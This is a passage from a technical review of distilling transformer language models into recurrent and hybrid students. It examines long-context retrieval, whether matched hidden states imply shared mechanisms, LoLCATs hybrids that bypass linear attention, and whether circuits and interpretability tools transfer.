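| Recurrent student | 56.0 | 64.1 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two students were equally good on short texts, but at 64K tokens the hybrid found the item 90.6% of the time and the recurrent student never did. The recurrent student's final hidden states can't have been close to the teacher's where it had to give the answer, or its output layer would have produced similar predictions. At 128K tokens, the hybrid did much better than the teacher, partly because it encodes token positions differently, so matching the teacher more closely at that length would have made it worse.

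A fixed-size memory can fail on long texts because it fills up or because it reaches states that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, call the second explanation the unexplored states hypothesis. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the values in the memory were almost twice as spread out at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. A hidden-state distance measured only on 2,048-token texts does not cover these later memory states.

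Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested the hypothesis by starting the memory from the state left by a different text instead of from zero. After about 500 more training steps with this change, models trained on 2,048-token texts could process 128K tokens without the usual rise in perplexity. The memory had not grown, so lack of capacity can't explain the original rise. Their models were trained from scratch, but a student aligned only on short texts has the same gap in its training.

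A student can also keep working on texts far longer than those used in distillation. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) converted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into a hybrid that kept a quarter of its attention layers. The student retrieved hidden items almost perfectly in texts of up to 65,536 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter hybrid made by the same method on three versions of this retrieval task. At 64K tokens, it scored 99.4% on one version but only 49.6% and 51.0% on the other two.

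## Whether the student computes its features the way the teacher does

A student can hold the right vector at every token and still have computed it differently. The argument from matching hidden states to matching computation has four statements:

1. The student's hidden states match the teacher's.
2. The same information is therefore present in both.
3. The student's later layers use that information as the teacher's do.
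4. The student's mixers obtained it by the same mechanism.

The safest inference is that matching hidden states contain the same information. When the plain distance between the two models' states at a token is small, any linear probe gives nearly the same reading on both. The inference fails if an average distance hides the loss of one feature, or if the models are run on different text from that used to measure the distance.

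Whether later layers use the information in the same way depends on which weights changed. A frozen feed-forward layer copied from the teacher still gives the same output for the same input. But the student's later mixers are new, and comparing hidden states doesn't show which parts of a hidden state a mixer uses. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are always equal in ordinary text, either both +1 or both −1. The teacher's next mixer uses the first coordinate, and the student's uses the second. The two models match exactly on ordinary text, but if an experimenter changes only the first coordinate, only the teacher's output changes.

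Even if the student's later layers use a hidden state the way the teacher's do, its earlier layers may have produced that state differently. A match at every layer is better evidence that the two networks compute their features the same way. If their hidden states match before and after a block, the block turns the same inputs into the same outputs on the texts compared, so any difference in computation lies inside the block. Matching only the last layer doesn't constrain each block in this way.

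A student could match the teacher's hidden states at every layer and still compute its output differently. In the two-head circuit for induction, the transformer's hidden state at "Curie" records that "Marie" came before, and a later head uses that record to predict "Curie" when "Marie" appears again. A recurrent student that matched every layer would have to write the same record, but its later mixer could still not use it and instead make the prediction with its own convolution and memory, as separately trained Mamba models do. An experimenter could test for this by erasing the record from both networks. The teacher would no longer predict "Curie", but a student that didn't use the record still would.

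### Outputs that converge while mixing matrices diverge

MOHAWK allows a direct comparison of mechanisms because it first matches mixing matrices and then only mixer outputs. Bick and colleagues kept measuring the distance between the matrices during the second stage, when it was no longer part of the loss. As the mixer outputs became more alike, the student's matrices first moved away from the teacher's and then back towards them.

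For example, suppose the teacher gives two past tokens the weights 1 and 0, and a simple student can only give both the same weight a. If the tokens' values are 10 and 1, the teacher's output is 10 and the student's is 11a.

| Student trained to match | a | Distance between weights | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 0.50 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| The output | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

Switching from the first loss to the second removes the output error and increases the distance between the weights.

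The increase depends on the student's limits. Let δ be the difference between one row of the student's mixing matrix and the same row of the teacher's, and let both models have the same values V. If the student could change every weight freely, gradient descent on half the squared output error would change the distance at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = -2\,\lVert\delta V\rVert^2,$$

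which is never positive. A real student can't change its weights one by one, because they all come from shared parameters. Its value projection, convolution and gate also train during this stage, so it has other ways to correct the output.

The later return towards the teacher's matrices also has a plausible explanation. Weights that compensate for the values in one text usually give the wrong output in another. If the values were unrelated to each other, with mean zero and variance σ² in each of their $d_v$ coordinates, the average squared output error would be

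$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta V\rVert^2 = \sigma^2 d_v\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

If the values could not be predicted from one another, only the teacher's own weights would bring the error to zero. Real values are partly predictable from one another, so other weights may also fit.

The result is therefore moderate evidence against inferring a shared mechanism from matching outputs, since the two can move in opposite directions. But the return suggests that matching outputs over many texts does favour something like the teacher's weights. The finished student could be further from the teacher or closer to it, because logit distillation then trains all the student's weights without any loss on the matrices.

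### Hybrids that bypass their linear attention

A clearer failure comes from Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*. They studied the hybrids made by *LoLCATs*, which combine sliding-window attention and linear attention inside each layer. In their own version, the window covered 64 tokens, linear attention handled everything earlier, and the two parts had equal weight:

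$$\hat a_t = \tfrac12\,\text{window}_t + \tfrac12\,\text{linear}_t.$$

The first stage of training minimized the squared error between this combined output and the output of the teacher's attention layer, and the second fine-tuned the model with LoRA. Benfeghoul and colleagues then switched off one part at a time in the trained models. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%. The last column is for a model that the *LoLCATs* developers trained and released themselves.

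| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original transformer* | *68.3* | *71.3* | *73.0* |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear attention only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| No attention | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Mistral-7B scored no worse with linear attention switched off, and linear attention alone was about as good as no attention. Attention's contribution to the score came almost entirely from the window. Llama-3-8B is a partial exception, because it lost 1.5 points without linear attention, mostly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

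The benchmarks required little linear attention. Mistral-7B scored 68.35% on WinoGrande with or without it, as expected if the sentences fit inside the 64-token window. Linear attention was also at a disadvantage when run alone, because it had learned to handle only tokens outside the window. Its low scores when run alone are therefore weaker evidence than the negligible drop in scores when it was removed.

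To find the cause, Benfeghoul and colleagues started from HedgeHog, an earlier method that trains linear attention alone to reproduce the teacher's attention weights. Linear attention applies a trained function, called the feature map, to queries and keys. They changed one part of the method at a time and tested Mistral-7B with only linear attention active, before any fine-tuning.

| What the training loss matched | Full-size feature map | Half-size feature map |
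|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Output of linear attention alone | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Combined output of window and linear attention | 35.4 | 34.6 |
| *No attention* | *34.4* | *34.4* |

With the combined loss, which *LoLCATs* uses, linear attention added almost nothing. This loss compares the teacher's output only with the sum of the linear attention and softmax window outputs, so it doesn't require linear attention to contribute any particular share. The window can already reproduce much of the teacher's output from recent tokens. The feature map's size mattered less, but its form also made a difference. Exponential versions scored 46 to 47, while a version with a simple cut-off at zero scored 36.

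The diagnosis is well supported only for Mistral-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, all three losses gave scores within 1.5 points of the score with no attention. On Llama-3-8B, only the loss that matches the output of linear attention alone gave a clear gain, to 38.2.

Benfeghoul and colleagues propose three remedies. The first trains linear attention alone and adds the window only at inference. The second, HedgeCATs, also trains linear attention alone, then fine-tunes briefly with the window added. The third, Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout (SSD), switches the window off at random during fine-tuning, 90% of the time in the first pass over the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that. The results below are for Mistral-7B.

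| Method | Both parts | Window only |
|---|---|---|
| *LoLCATs* hybrid | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Window added after training | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| HedgeCATs, one pass | 65.9 | 65.1 |
| HedgeCATs, five passes | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| SSD, one pass | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| SSD, five passes | 66.3 | 64.0 |

Linear attention now contributes in every case, but with HedgeCATs it adds only 0.8 points or less. Its contribution also shrinks as fine-tuning continues, even with SSD, so training still tends to make the hybrid rely more on the window again. The hybrid's average also depends on the details of the schedule. It fell to 61.4 after five passes when the window was off half the time and grew from 4 to 64 tokens.

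Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that actually using linear attention improves accuracy. The support for this is weak on Mistral-7B, where the best setting of each remedy beats the *LoLCATs* hybrid by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. None of the remedies helped on MMLU, where the hybrids stayed near 45% and the transformer scored 53.5%.

The problem may be common in mixers that include a window. Benfeghoul and colleagues note that published results for Liger, another hybrid conversion, follow the same pattern. Another case may be the xLSTM students that found hidden items about as often as the items fell inside their 512-token windows. In all these models, a loss or a benchmark score can look good while the part meant to replace long-range attention contributes little.

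### Swapping hidden states between texts

Switching off a component is called ablation. It shows whether a network depends on the component, but not what information the component carries. An interchange intervention is more specific. The experimenter runs a network on one text, x′, and saves its hidden states after layer l at a chosen set of tokens P. The network then runs on another text, x, with the saved states in place of its own at those tokens. If $F_{l,P}(x, x')$ is the resulting output, a student that uses its hidden states as the teacher does should satisfy

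$$F^{\text{student}}_{l,P}(x,x') \approx F^{\text{teacher}}_{l,P}(x,x').$$

Some tokens have to keep their own states, because swapping the hidden states at every token would produce each network's ordinary output for x′. In the example with two equal coordinates, swapping the whole vector would also fail to reveal the difference between the models, because both coordinates would change together. The experimenter would have to swap only one of them.

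Wu, Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a training loss in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021). The loss is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs after the same swap. They object that ordinary hidden-state matching may push a student to copy every aspect of the teacher's states, regardless of its role in the computation. In one illustration, both models predict the missing word after "I ate some", with states swapped in from a sentence about water. The teacher predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", so training moves the student towards "pizza".

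The teacher was the 12-layer BERT, and the students had three or six layers. At each step, Wu and colleagues chose one student layer at random, swapped the states of 30% of the tokens, and made the same swap in the corresponding teacher layers. They added this loss to three standard ones, including a cosine loss on the last hidden state. The table gives averages over 15 runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

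| Student | Perplexity, standard losses | Perplexity, with swaps | GLUE, standard losses | GLUE, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 29.5 | 24.9 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| 6 layers | 15.7 | 13.6 | 75.8 | 76.7 |

Swapping at every layer lowered the six-layer student's perplexity more than swapping only at the middle layer, which gave a perplexity of 14.3. Lower perplexity doesn't by itself show that the student's hidden states play the same roles as the teacher's. Each swap also gives the student another teacher output to learn from, so some of the gain may come from the extra training signal.

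Both BERT models use attention, but the loss needs only one hidden state per token between blocks, so it could also train a recurrent student. Swapping a hidden state in the teacher changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to, whereas in the student it changes what the later layers write into their memories. The loss would therefore penalise a student that stored the record of "Marie" in its hidden state at "Curie" but did not use it afterwards, if the swaps during training changed that record.

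### Circuits in distilled students

Distillation can rearrange a network's circuits even when the student keeps the teacher's kind of mixer. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. Both models had to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. Haskins and Adams scored each model by the logit of the correct next number minus that of the last number shown, and measured how this score changed when they ablated a single attention head.

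| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the final token | −42% | −73% |
| Attends to the last number, to be continued | −35% | −78% |

The student has counterparts of all three heads but depends on each much more than the teacher does. It lacks another GPT-2 head, which detects repeated elements, and one of its feed-forward parts appears to do the work of two in the teacher. Haskins and Adams found that a student of BERT and a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama-3.1-8B also rely more heavily on single components than their teachers do.

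*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) studied the same GPT-2 pair on two tasks with well-known circuits. One task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2 was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 attended to the text almost exactly as head 1 in the teacher's layer 9 did, with an average correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams had matched the same two heads on their number task.

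The student's heads are probably the teacher's own, copied before training began. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, and all three pairs of heads in the table have the same head number in both models: head 4 in GPT-2's layer 4 and DistilGPT-2's layer 2, head 11 in layers 7 and 3, and head 1 in layers 9 and 4. Copying is a simpler explanation than Faumi and Sumanathilaka's, which is that distillation moved the teacher's mechanism to a shallower layer. If the heads were copied, the mechanism survived because of the copied weights, and training on the teacher's outputs only had to preserve it.

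The other task is to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. For example, if Mary and John are at a shop and John gives away a bottle of milk, the missing name is "Mary". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Certain heads in GPT-2's last three layers attend selectively to the right name, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no such head in the student. They suggest this circuit needs more layers than the student has.

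High similarity scores accompanied this failure. Average CKA between the two models, at layers of the same relative depth, was 0.92. Faumi and Sumanathilaka computed it from one average vector per story, however, which could easily hide a difference at a single name. Haskins and Adams designed their own score to catch such differences. It matches each teacher component to its most similar student component and averages

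$$\text{similarity} \times \big(1 - |\text{difference in influence}|\big),$$

where influence is the effect of ablating the component, relative to the largest such effect in the same model. On the task with the names, the score was still 0.92, although their figures imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average. Most components have little influence in either model and count as agreeing. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77 on the number task.

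These students learned mainly from output probabilities. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tested whether matching internal vectors transfers a mechanism. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the task was to remember which object is in which box. They paired student and teacher heads that had similar effects when ablated, then trained only the student's circuit heads, with a CKA loss on each pair. The table compares this with two other ways of training the same heads in a 1-billion-parameter student.

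| Training | Accuracy | CKA between paired heads | Attention to the correct object | Correlation of causal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Answers and CKA on whole layers | 0.74 | 0.45 | not reported | not reported |
| Answers and CKA on paired heads | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The last column gives the rank correlation between how strongly each student head and its paired teacher head affect the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.18 to 0.55 as evidence that the mechanism transferred. A correlation of 0.55 still leaves many heads with different roles, but it is much higher than training on answers alone achieved. Most conversions match whole layers, but matching the attention output of whole layers hardly increased the similarity between paired heads. Correct pairing also matters,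 since accuracy fell to 0.58, below the untrained student's, when heads were paired at random.

For a student with a different mixer, the best circuit evidence comes from Llamba-8B, the Mamba-2 student of Llama-3.1-8B. Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of both models. Knowledge scores declined steadily, while MMLU accuracy stayed almost constant until they removed one particular layer, when it collapsed. Both models concentrate retrieval in a few gather-and-aggregate heads. In later work on hybrids, they describe the recurrent version of these heads as implicitly approximating what attention does explicitly.

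This supports a shared mechanism at a coarse level. But Falcon-Mamba, which had no transformer teacher, has the same division of labour, so alignment need not be the cause in Llamba. Each student head in MOHAWK imitates one particular attention head, which allows a stricter test. Researchers could ablate every head and its counterpart and compare the effects, as Wadhwa and colleagues did. If alignment transferred the mechanism, the effects should match much more closely between counterparts than between randomly paired heads.

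### Using the teacher's tools on the student

An aligned student would be easier to study if probes, steering vectors and SAEs made for the teacher worked on it unchanged, without the linear map that separately trained models need. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested this for SAEs by applying ones trained on GPT-2 to DistilGPT-2's hidden states and correlating each feature's activation in the two models. For middle and late layers at the same relative depth, the average correlation was about 0.53, and the features were about half as active in the student.

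Similar hidden states did not ensure similar features. In the first layer, the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the average correlation between their features was 0.34. The SAEs may not have worked properly in this test. In some layers, the number of active features per token differed between the models by more than a thousand, though an SAE should activate only a small number at once. The reported correlations could therefore underestimate how well the tools transfer.

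DistilGPT-2 also has half the teacher's layers and uses attention, so the test doesn't settle the question for students with a different sequence mixer. Phi-Mamba's success with frozen weights provides indirect evidence. The frozen parts read hidden states through fixed directions, much as probes and SAEs do, so tools that read the same directions should work too. This evidence doesn't extend to probes for properties that the frozen parts ignore, or to any tool used on a student whose copied weights changed a great deal in training.

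Steering also depends on the student's later mixers. In a transformer, a steering vector added at one token changes a key and a value that every later token can look up. In a recurrent student, the change enters a memory where it may fade or be overwritten, so its effect could weaken over a long text even if it initially matched the effect in the teacher. Mohan and colleagues showed that a recurrent model can respond to steering when they improved Mamba's benchmark scores by amplifying some of its activations. But they used Mamba itself to choose the activations and how much to amplify them, so their result doesn't show that a recurrent student would respond to its teacher's vectors.

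A direct test on a converted model would need little new training. Researchers could run each of the teacher's tools on the student and compare the results with those from the same kind of tool fitted to the student. If the fitted tool worked and the teacher's didn't, the student would have the information in a different form. If neither worked, the student would probably have lost the information. For steering, researchers would also need to measure the effect at increasing distances from the steered token, on texts longer than those used for alignment.
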